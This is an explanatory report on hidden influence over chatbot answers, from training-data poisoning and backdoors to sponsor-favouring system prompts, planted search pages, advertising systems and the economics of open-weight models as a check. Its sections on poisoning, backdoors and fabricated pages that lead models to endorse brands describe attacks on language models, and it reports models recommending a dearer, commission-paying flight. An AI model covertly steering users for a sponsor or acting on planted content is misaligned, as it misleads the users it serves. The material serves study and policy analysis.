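# Open-weight models as a check on hidden influence over chatbot answers

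## How a chatbot's answer is made and who can change it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answers questions with a large language model, a program that composes text piece by piece from patterns in a very large body of writing. People ask chatbots for facts, shopping advice and help judging political claims. A company that runs a chatbot could make small changes to its answers for money, as a favour or under pressure. One proposed protection is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. How much it protects depends on how an answer is made and who can change it.

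Suppose a student asks a chatbot which of two laptops to buy, and the maker of the more expensive one has paid for a favourable reply. Or suppose a voter asks which of two candidates' tax plans is better for a middle-income family, and the chatbot's owner wants one of the candidates to win. The chatbot can favour one side without saying anything false. It can describe the more expensive laptop's screen first and its price last, or describe one plan's tax cut and omit the spending cuts that pay for it.

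In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested hidden influence on shopping with 2,012 participants, who each chose a book from a catalogue using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored without telling participants. Participants picked a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% with ordinary search placement, and the vast majority noticed no steering.

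Several parties can influence a chatbot's reply. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The host runs the model for users and writes its standing instructions. The user asks the question. Outside parties, such as advertisers, governments and website owners, have no access to the model itself, so they must persuade the developer or host, or place material where the model will pick it up. OpenAI is both developer and host of ChatGPT. When a shop builds an assistant on an OpenAI model, the two companies share the host's role. The shop writes instructions for its assistant, while OpenAI runs the model and can add instructions that outrank the shop's.

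### The layers of an answer

The first layer is the training data. A developer trains a model on text, most of it from the web, by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts that text well. The weights retain associations from the text, including which laptop brands reviewers tend to call reliable. No single party controls the training data, since site owners decide what their pages carry, organisations such as Common Crawl copy the pages in bulk, and developers filter the copies.

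An outside party can try to reach the training data by content seeding, which means publishing web material to change what models learn or retrieve. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment posted under a web article reaches the training data. They detected comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted in simulation, and 5.5% of the pages then survived the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that an attempt on a given page succeeds.

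That is low, but automated posting is cheap and the number of documents an attacker needs may be small. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 planted documents compromised models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean text the training data contained. At a rate of 0.13%, planting 250 documents would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. However, those documents installed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, which is different from a general preference for one brand. When Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën and Renault, the models shifted towards the favoured name. Later training on clean examples removed most of the shift, leaving under 15% of it in a model with 709 million parameters. A laptop maker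 who tried this would have to wait for the next model and could not count on the result, but the student would see no trace of the attempt whether or not it worked.

Fine-tuning, the second layer, is further training that changes a model's behaviour. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Peter (2025), in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power*, identifies fine-tuning as the step that lets a company control what its model will and will not say. Anyone else who has the model's weights can also fine-tune it. For example, soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that reportedly followed Chinese censorship guidelines, the American company Perplexity retrained it.

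A small amount of further training can shift a model's answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues took Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained it further on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when the researchers compared them in Chinese. The researchers trained it on running text, as in the first stage of training, whereas companies usually fine-tune on sample answers and ratings. A developer who wanted to favour one candidate's tax plan could use either method. Voters would have no written instruction to inspect, because the preference would be spread across the model's weights.

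The system prompt is a set of standing written instructions that the host gives the model and the user normally does not see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that even a suggestion in the system prompt can influence a model's recommendations. They gave 23 models a choice between a cheap flight and one that cost almost twice as much. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, prioritising airlines that paid commission. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, and newer models have since replaced both.

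A host can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, tracked the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok through one week of July 2025, when the company added and deleted lines about politically incorrect claims and about whether answers should draw on Elon Musk's stated beliefs. They could do this because xAI publishes Grok's prompts. Most companies keep theirs confidential, and some also instruct the model not to reveal them.

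Instructions in a system prompt usually outrank the user's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then the user's requests. Text from web pages and tools has no authority by default. In one example, a shop tells the model to steer customers who ask about competitors back to the shop's goods, and the approved reply does so. OpenAI holds itself to a stricter standard in its own products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats the company's commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in services such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages other businesses to adopt its principles for these services but does not require them to. Users cannot directly check whether OpenAI keeps this commitment, because they may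 never see the system messages it covers.

Users can still counter some of this in their messages. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports experiments on sponsored recommendations in twelve models, in which adding a user instruction of thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the effect in every model, except for harmful sponsored products. The remedy also requires users to suspect something and know what to type.

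Before answering, many chatbots search the web or use outside programs, called tools, for tasks such as checking prices and making bookings. The host's software puts the results into the model's context, the text from which the model composes its reply. The host chooses the search engine and the tools, but outside parties write most of what comes back. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, replaced some genuine search results with fabricated pages promoting a chosen brand, on questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Models endorsed the brand in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31.4% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. Several pages that seemed to agree independently worked better than one page repeated. These rates apply only if an attacker has already got the planted pages into the search results.

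A user can open the pages that a chatbot cites, but tool results are harder to follow. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. Only 0.57% showed evidence of advertising. Of the advertisements the researchers collected, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label. A label in a tool result reaches the user only if the model repeats it.

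The last layer is the display around the answer, which the host arranges and the user sees in full. Qiu and Mei (2026) report in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that, as of May 2026, the major services that carried advertisements, including ChatGPT, labelled them and kept them separate from the generated text.

### Open-weight, closed and open-source models

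A closed model is available only through its developer's service or that of a licensed partner. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, but may keep the training data and code secret. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that people use the term "open source" loosely, with no agreed meaning. In the strict sense used here, a fully open source model comes with its weights, training data and code, as Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI does. To investigate the student's question, someone could use published weights to test what the model does with laptop brands, but would need the published training data to see which reviews it learned from.

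People can run an open-weight model on their own machine or on hardware rented from a cloud company, or use it through an app that someone else runs. Which option is practical depends largely on the model's size. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, even in a compressed form, needed graphics processors costing at least $200,000 at early-2025 prices. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1, with 8 billion parameters, ran on a personal computer. People who rent hardware pay by the hour instead of buying it, but they still have to set the model up.

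| Layer | Own machine | Rented hardware | Someone else's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Fine-tuning | Developer, then user | Developer, then user | Developer, then host |
| System prompt | User | User | Host |
| Search and tools | User chooses them; outsiders write the content | User chooses them; outsiders write the content | Host chooses them; outsiders write the content |
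| Display | User | User | Host |
| The hardware | User | Cloud company | Host or its supplier |

Users who run the model themselves therefore avoid a host's hidden instructions and unannounced version changes. Any preference the developer trained into the weights remains unless the user finds it and trains it out, and planted web pages can still reach the model if the user connects it to a search engine. People who use an app built on an open-weight model gain much less, because the app's host can fine-tune the model, instruct it and filter its sources just as the host of a closed model can. They also may not know which model the app uses.

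### What counts as steering

Steering means any deliberate change that makes a model's answers favour a product, person or view for the benefit of someone other than the user. When it works through the weights or the standing instructions, it is model-level influence, as distinct from a separate advertisement or planted web pages. Qiu and Mei offer a way to measure the commercial kind. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences, c the conversation and π the intervention, for instance an extra line in the system prompt. The influence is then

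P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c),

the probability that the model recommends x with the intervention in place, minus the probability without any. If a chatbot would recommend the dearer laptop to 40 of every 100 such students, and to 65 after the maker's payment, the influence is 25 percentage points. The calculation requires a version of the system without the intervention, which the host has and the student does not.

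The problem with steering is the conflict of interest, which exists even when the sponsored laptop is the right one and the user is no worse off. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that a chatbot has no fiduciary duty, the obligation of some professional advisers to act in a client's best interest, and that it could put an advertiser first without the user knowing.

Unintended bias can produce the same answers as deliberate steering. A model may favour a laptop brand because its training text happened to contain more praise for it, and OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that contradicts the company's own rules. Users cannot tell from the wording of an answer whether the bias was intended.

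Safety refusals are deliberate, but their purpose is to prevent harm. Training a model to withhold bomb-making instructions doesn't favour any product or candidate. If the model refused to discuss one candidate's tax record but discussed the other's, the refusal would be steering, even if the developer called it a safety measure.

A labelled advertisement beside the answer serves the advertiser openly and leaves the answer unchanged. A label alone does not put a promotion in this category. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbot itself did the promoting, and explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the promotion's effect.

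### The argument and the counter-argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has done much to popularise the argument for open-weight models, which is that anyone can download them, so independent researchers can examine them for hidden preferences. People who distrust a company's chatbot can also switch to an open model, if one is good enough to replace it. Peter adds that fine-tuning has become cheap enough for governments or doctors' associations to adapt a model to their own public.

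The counter-argument is that products and ideas compete on their merits no matter who runs the chatbot. A poor laptop gets bad reviews, opponents criticize a weak tax plan, and a chatbot that keeps recommending either will lose users to its rivals. OpenAI relies on similar reasoning when it gives businesses wide latitude over their assistants. It expects that businesses that restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market".

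## The case for open-weight models as a check

People who argue for open-weight models agree with OpenAI that competition can discipline a company, but they doubt that a handful of closed services supply enough of it. Their case has five steps:

1. AI assistants will mediate much of what people read.
2. Every model has some bias.
3. Companies that run closed models have a motive to steer answers and the means to do it.
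4. Open-weight models let people leave those companies, and let them inspect, modify and compare models.
5. Fear of losing users will therefore deter companies from steering, or users will escape it.

In 2026 Yann LeCun, the human rights advocate Alex Gladstein, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and a large group of technology companies each made a version of this case, but they defend different steps of it. None of them says much about the third step, which concerns paid or political steering.

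### Four versions of the argument

LeCun concentrates on the first two steps. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) is a transcript of his keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week. In it, he observed that people already ask an assistant instead of going to a library or a primary source, and he expects smart glasses to make them do this constantly. If a few companies in the United States and China supply all the assistants, he argued, their biases will reach everyone's culture, values and politics. He did not accuse these companies of selling answers, and the problem he described would remain even if they were scrupulous, because "there is no such thing as an unbiased AI system."

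LeCun's remedy for biased assistants is to have many of them, which is how a democracy copes with biased newspapers. He drew the same parallel at the VivaTech fair, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Most countries cannot afford to train a competitive model alone, so he proposes that they train one together and then fine-tune it for their own populations. In Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI, each participant would train on its own data and share only parameters with the others. LeCun concedes that people will use whichever system is best, but he expects the shared model to overtake the closed ones, much as free software displaced the proprietary systems that ran websites in the 1990s.

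Analytics India Magazine's *AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees* shows LeCun making this argument when he was still Meta's AI chief. Meta was then giving away its Llama models. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which is pursuing a different kind of AI from today's language models, so free language models would do little harm to his own product. Project Tapestry's participants include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which sell the chips that such models run on.

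*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) illustrates the risk of surveillance with a dissident who needs an assistant's help to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can ask the company for them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments do not have. Running an open-weight model on her own laptop avoids both problems.

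This argument supports the fourth step, that people can leave, but the reason for leaving is privacy. Privacy also matters for steering, because a host can use what it knows of a user's history to tailor its persuasion, but not if it never sees the question. Gladstein admits that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak for the assistants that activists need. He works with the Human Rights Foundation, which equips activists with AI assistants, so he has a stake in that programme but, as far as the article shows, none in the sale of any model.

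Zuckerberg's version of the argument is about power. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed on 10 August 2026, argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to AI companies, arguing that several leading developers whose models have different values could check one another, and that people would refuse to adopt an assistant that served its maker's values instead of their own. In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, an interview about the essay, he called centralisation a bigger worry than any specific risk that others raise. Meta was releasing the weights of one new model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of a version of a larger model, Muse Spark 1.2.

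Zuckerberg thus defends the fourth and fifth steps, and relies on users to notice when an assistant works against them, but his own example shows why that is hard. His assistant plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake together, then orders the ingredients. If a flour company paid for a place in that order, the cake would taste much the same and he would have no reason to suspect anything. Meta's business depends on such payments. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026) reports that the company earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter, and notes that the essay never uses the word "advertising".

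The technology companies set out their case in an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights keep customers from becoming dependent on one provider and create competition in models, chips and cloud computing. They also argue that a broad community can test an open model, while closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The failures they have in mind are security breaches, misuse and faults. They do not mention a company selling influence over its chatbot's answers or slanting them to suit a politician.

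Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs one, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and start-ups save money by building on free models. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, attributed the absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to their interest in selling expensive closed models. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) also reported that all three were missing from the first 25 names. But Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) soon counted 32 signatories, including OpenAI, and a later list of more than 200 includes Google but not Anthropic. Commercial interest evidently did not stop OpenAI and Google, two of the largest sellers of closed models, from signing.

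### Exit and inspection

The fourth step combines exit and inspection. Once users know about steering, they can punish the company by leaving, which costs it money. Inspection is one way for them to find out.

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how much each contributes. Let b be the sponsor's payment per user, d the chance that the steering comes to light, m the share of users who then leave, and v the profit the company would otherwise have made from a user. Steering pays when

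b > d × m × v.

Suppose the maker of the expensive laptop pays $6 per user and each user is worth $40 in profit.

| Chance of exposure (d) | Share who then leave (m) | Expected loss per user | Does steering pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | $2 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1 | $4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $10 | No |

With these figures, honesty is more profitable only when d × m, the chance of exposure times the share of users who would leave on hearing of it, exceeds 0.15. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the company makes more by taking the money even if every user would leave. If the chance is one in two, it makes more by refusing if half of them would leave. Good alternatives raise m, but when d is below 0.15, no number of rivals is enough. If users have nowhere to go, m is close to zero and the company can keep most of its profit even after exposure.

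The inequality leaves out fines, lawsuits and employees who resign in protest, all of which would make steering more costly. It also fits political steering less well, because b may then be the value an owner places on an election result or the harm a government threatens to do, neither of which has a market price. The value of v also varies a great deal. A subscriber may be worth $40, but if a free user is worth only $10, the company in the last row of the table would expect to lose $2.50 per user and would accept the sponsor's $6. Free users would then have less protection than paying ones.

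Publishing a model's weights raises d mainly for that model. Suppose the student from the previous section downloads an open model, and a researcher shows that it doesn't favor either laptop. The student can rely on that model but has learned nothing about the closed chatbot that recommended the expensive laptop last week, because its weights and system prompt are still secret. A large gap between the open model's answers and the closed chatbot's is a reason to look more closely, but it is weak evidence by itself, since two models with no hidden influence will also give different answers if they were trained on different text.

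People can't inspect even an open model just by reading its weights. The signatories of the industry letter compare open weights to open-source software, which programmers can check line by line. Huxiu objects that nobody can read billions of numbers this way, and that the signatories have therefore shown only that open models are testable, which is a weaker claim than transparency. The objection is fair, but testing with access to the weights may still find things that testing without it would miss.

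A voter who distrusts a chatbot's owner can switch to an open-weight model without waiting for proof, and so escape any steering in the old service. This is the strongest part of the case for individuals, but it does much less to deter companies. The threat of losing users deters steering only if users can tell honest companies from dishonest ones. If they suspect every large company equally, an honest company loses as many users as a dishonest one and gains nothing by being honest.

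### Would more competitors keep chatbots honest?

Economists have studied related problems, but their results depend on assumptions that chatbots only partly meet. The most optimistic result comes from *Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982), which argues that even a monopolist may have to behave well if newcomers can enter the market freely and leave it at no cost. Entry is free if a newcomer has no disadvantage in its methods or in the quality customers perceive, and exit is costless if it can recover whatever it spent on entering. A newcomer can then copy the monopolist's product, charge slightly less, collect the profit and leave before prices change. The threat of this "hit-and-run entry" keeps profits at a normal level and eliminates waste, and with two or more sellers it brings the price down to the cost of producing one more unit.

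Open weights bring the chatbot market closer to these conditions. A new host can download a model instead of spending heavily to train one. It can also rent hardware by the hour and stop renting if the business fails. The newcomer still has to overcome the established company's reputation and its customers' habits, and possibly a gap in quality between open and closed models. Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and warned that real markets rarely, if ever, meet it.

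Users must also be able to recognize a better product, and this condition matters more for steering. Baumol's newcomer wins customers with a lower price, which everyone can see, but an honest answer about laptops looks much like a steered one. Suppose every chatbot company earns $6 per user from sponsors. Competition will push them to spend that money on attracting users with benefits they can see, such as longer free sessions or faster replies, while the answers stay steered. Competition may even make steering more tempting because it reduces v, and a company that earns little from each user has little to lose when one leaves.

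Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why an honest rival may not try to expose the practice. A hotel might sell rooms below cost and recover the money from overpriced extras, such as the minibar. A competitor could advertise honest prices for both and warn travellers about the trick. But travellers who heed the warning do best by booking the first hotel's cheap room and avoiding the minibar, so the honest hotel has paid to educate its rival's customers. If enough travellers never think about the extras, hotels in a competitive market keep hiding these prices even when disclosure costs nothing.

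Gabaix and Laibson assume that some customers overlook the hidden charge and that the others can avoid it at a modest cost. A free chatbot with paid recommendations fits the first assumption well and the second in part. A student who learns about the sponsor can keep using the free service for homework and look up laptops elsewhere, so an honest competitor that exposed the deal might gain very few customers. But avoiding the problem is harder for chatbot users than for hotel guests, because users have no equivalent of the minibar's price list to show them which answers somebody paid for. Journalists and academic researchers have better reasons than competitors to expose steering, because they gain from the discovery itself.

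The economics of news gives more support to LeCun's comparison with the press. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, modelled a government that pays news outlets to suppress evidence of its own misconduct. Let n be the number of outlets, r the value to the government of staying in power, and a the revenue from the story for an outlet that is alone in printing it. Let τ stand for the difficulty of passing money to an outlet, so that the government must spend τ dollars for each dollar the outlet receives. The government can buy silence only if

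n ≤ r / (τa).

When all the other outlets have agreed to keep quiet, the last one could print the story and take the whole audience, so its silence is worth a. Every outlet is in that position, so the government must pay each one as much as it would pay a monopolist. With invented figures of $100 million for r, $8 million for a and 1 for τ, the government can afford to silence 12 outlets for $96 million. A thirteenth would bring the bill to $104 million, and the government would give up.

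Two further results from Besley and Prat support the case for open weights. Lower entry costs make capture less likely because more outlets can survive, and open weights lower the cost of starting a chatbot service. Capture also becomes harder as τ rises, for instance when owners have no other businesses that a government could favour. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, there is no host for a sponsor to pay, so the sponsor would have had to reach the developer before the release.

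The data fit this argument, though Besley and Prat stress that they cannot show cause and effect. In their sample of 88 countries, heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the five largest outlets held more than three quarters of the newspaper market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher in the concentrated markets, at 3.5 compared with 2.4 elsewhere on a scale from 0 to 6.

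Chatbots depart from the assumptions of Besley and Prat's model in ways that weaken the protection it describes. The model assumes that outlets can hide news but cannot invent it, and that every voter learns of a story if one outlet prints it. A chatbot can mislead through emphasis without hiding any particular fact. Its answers are also private, so if one chatbot describes both candidates' tax plans fairly, users of another don't learn of it.

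Besley and Prat's result requires that an outlet earn more from a story when fewer competitors carry it, though, as they point out, it does not require every voter to learn the news. Newspapers can meet this condition because readers can see which paper has the scandal on its front page and buy it. Chatbot users cannot see which service gave the honest answer, so an honest service gains little when its competitors take a sponsor's money. Influencing chatbots is also easier for the sponsor, who does not have to pay every company. A government that silences nine newspapers out of ten has wasted its money, because the tenth prints the story, but a laptop maker that pays one chatbot with 60% of the users can influence up to 60% of all users, whatever the other companies do.

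Besley and Prat extended their model to let outlets choose how much to spend on investigation, and found that governments would pay off only the well-resourced ones, because small outlets rarely find anything worth suppressing. A sponsor of chatbot answers would also have good reason to pay the most popular services and ignore a small honest one, though in this case because the popular services have the most users.

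Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, reviewed this and other research and concluded that competition is a dependable remedy when bias comes from the supplier, as it does with paid steering. One of their examples is the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. After the Nixon administration obtained a court order against the *New York Times*, Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers, offered them to three television networks. All three refused, and the *Washington Post* then agreed to publish. The public learned the truth because another newspaper was available and because Ellsberg had a document that anyone could examine. A leaked contract with a sponsor could similarly expose paid steering in a chatbot, and newspapers would print it whether or not open-weight models existed. Open models would then give angry users an alternative to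 that chatbot.

Gentzkow and Shapiro note that a government may deter any number of outlets from printing a story by threatening to punish them, rather than paying them not to print it. If the threatened punishment is severe enough, nobody prints the story and the government never has to carry it out. So having more chatbot companies would add little protection against a government that could threaten them all, though it would struggle to threaten everyone who had already downloaded a model.

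The comparison with a diverse press also depends on readers consulting more than one source. When a bribery scandal implicated mainly Republican congressmen in the nineteenth century, Republican newspapers called it slander, while Democratic ones reported most of the facts. People who bought both kinds of paper, as many in large cities did, could work out what had happened. Gentzkow and Shapiro caution that competition may have a very different effect on someone who reads only one source. LeCun expects people to ask one assistant everything, which would put them in that position. Rival assistants would help them only if they changed the answers that people's own assistant gives.

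Many assistants may still offer few independent views. Gentzkow and Shapiro observe that extra newspapers add little if they all reprint the same wire stories. Project Tapestry faces this problem because its partners would build their national assistants on one shared model. Fine-tuning could give these assistants different values, but a preference that entered the shared model during training might survive in all of them. Assistants built on separately trained models would better match LeCun's diverse press, but they would cost far more.

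When bias comes from customers, competition can make it worse. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. In their model, newspapers competing on divisive subjects split the market and slant towards extreme positions, and only someone who reads all of them gets a balanced picture. Similarly, a voter who leaves a chatbot because its answers about taxes seem unfair may settle on an open model that somebody has fine-tuned to agree with them. The assistants Zuckerberg has promised, which would share each person's values, would serve the same demand.

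Bias in chatbot answers may depend as much on how often users discover the truth for themselves as on the number of competitors. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) predicts less bias where consumers later receive independent evidence of what was true. A student who buys a laptop on a chatbot's advice finds out within weeks whether it is slow, though not whether another laptop would have been better value. A voter who asks about a tax plan may wait years to see its effects, and even then economists will disagree about how much of the result the plan caused.

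## How advertisers can influence answers

Two Stanford doctoral students introduced their new search engine, Google, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998). In an appendix, they wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". A search for "cellular phone" on their prototype returned, near the top, a study of how phones distract drivers. A search engine that sold advertisements to phone companies would have had trouble justifying that result to those companies.

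OpenText, a competing search engine, reportedly sold companies the top positions for particular searches. Users were outraged, and OpenText ceased to be a serious competitor. But Brin and Page thought the market would probably tolerate subtler bias, such as slightly raising friendly companies' scores and lowering their rivals'. They also noticed that search engines can earn advertising money from poor results even when nobody has paid to change them. When they typed a large airline's name into one major search engine, it did not return the airline's homepage, and the airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. A better search engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary.

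"The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine", a 1998 paper by Google's founders, called for a competitive, transparent, academic search engine to counter the influence of advertising on search results. Google instead became one of the world's largest advertising companies. Supporters of open-weight models want something close to the paper's proposal for chatbots.

### What companies sell now

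OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the advertisements are shown to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day. The advertisements appear below the answer and are labelled "sponsored". OpenAI does not show them in conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to users it believes are under 18. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, but not users' conversations.

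ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the programme covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. The August rate was less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, and Meta earned about 59 times that annual figure from advertising in a single quarter. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to find more places to sell ads.

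OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had made agreements with two companies whose software lets advertisers bid for space on many websites at once.

OpenAI's central promise is answer independence, which means that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the company separates the two. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching advertisements, and a language model reads the chat and nominates candidates. Filters remove unsuitable ones, an auction sets the placement and price, and another model writes a neutral introduction.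 The services, models and code used for advertising are separate from those that produce the answer. The advertising system receives information from the conversation, but OpenAI promises that it passes none back.

If that description is accurate, winning an auction cannot change the answer above the advertisement. OpenAI could still change the model's training or system prompt for a sponsor, though doing so would break the company's promise. The incentive that Brin and Page saw in the airline case would also remain. A vague answer about laptops could make the advertisement beneath it more valuable, even if the two systems never exchanged data.

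Outsiders can see where an advertisement appears, but not whether it affected the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit which found that ChatGPT keeps advertisements below the generated text, and Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, examined who sees them. Advertisers also have limited information. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, reported on 26 November that they cannot see the queries that OpenAI's system writes to match their advertisements to chats.

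Qiu and Mei compared the official policies of the main services as of May 2026. They report that Google shows advertisements above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. These advertisements come from the same campaigns and auctions as Google's ordinary search advertisements. In 2025, Google also began testing advertisements in AI Mode, its conversational version of search. Microsoft's Copilot puts advertisements below its response, with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation. Perplexity shows product listings but states that advertisers cannot pay to appear in them.

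None of the companies in this comparison says it sells changes to the generated answer itself. Elon Musk made the clearest announcement of such a plan in August 2025, when he told advertisers they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of paid advertising inside Grok as of May 2026.

OpenAI's plans are less clear. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reported that the company intended to test more conversational advertisements, but gave no date. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, on going "beyond static messages and links". It takes this as a sign that advertisements could become part of the answer. But the phrase could also describe a separate advertisement that users can ask questions about, and OpenAI has promised always to keep advertisements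 and answers apart.

### Four kinds of commercial influence

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) distinguishes static advertisements, which do not change the answer, from generative ones, in which the model uses sponsored information as it writes the answer. Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four tiers, each harder to observe than the one before.

| Tier | What changes | Example | What a sponsor might pay for |
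|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The product named | The chatbot recommends a particular laptop | Views or clicks |
| 2 | The framing | Asked how to get fit, the chatbot advises buying a good treadmill | More frequent mention of treadmills |
| 3 | The user's next step | A travel assistant looks for hotels on Expedia and never on Booking.com | Each booking |
| 4 | Lasting preferences | Over many conversations, the chatbot treats one brand as the standard of quality | A long contract, judged by surveys of the brand's reputation |

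In the treadmill example, the sponsor is a manufacturer that dominates the market, so it profits from advice to buy any treadmill. Let x be its product, X a category of advice, u the user's preferences and c the conversation. The probability that the user ends up with x is

P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) × P(X | u, c),

summed over the categories. Suppose the chatbot recommends a treadmill to 20 of every 100 people who ask about fitness, and half of them choose the leading brand, which makes 10 sales. If the manufacturer pays to raise the 20 to 40, it makes 20 sales. The chatbot has never mentioned the brand, so there is no sentence to which anyone could attach a "sponsored" label.

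An assistant that acts for its user can exclude a competitor. A low-ranked hotel site still appears in search results, but if the assistant queries only Expedia, the user never sees what Booking.com would have offered. Companies have also experimented with guiding the user's next step. Perplexity, for example, sold sponsored follow-up questions, which it has reportedly phased out.

The case for the fourth tier is the weakest. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of companies using chatbots to shape preferences over time for commercial gain. They rely on research into political persuasion and biased writing assistants. That research shows that language models can shift opinions, but not that a sponsor could use one to build loyalty to a laptop brand.

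A company that owns both a chatbot and an online shop could make the chatbot favour the company's goods without any outside sponsor. The student asking about laptops would then see the same kind of answer as if a manufacturer had paid.

### How a place in an answer could be sold

Companies can auction fixed spaces on a web page, but a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until the model writes it. Qiu and Mei list several academic proposals for selling advertising without fixed spaces. In one, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024) propose auctioning each segment of an answer, such as a paragraph. The system picks an advertisement at random, with probability proportional to its bid multiplied by its relevance score, and the model includes the winner in the text.

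Suppose two manufacturers compete for a paragraph in the student's answer:

| Manufacturer | Bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 60% |
| B | $6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 40% |

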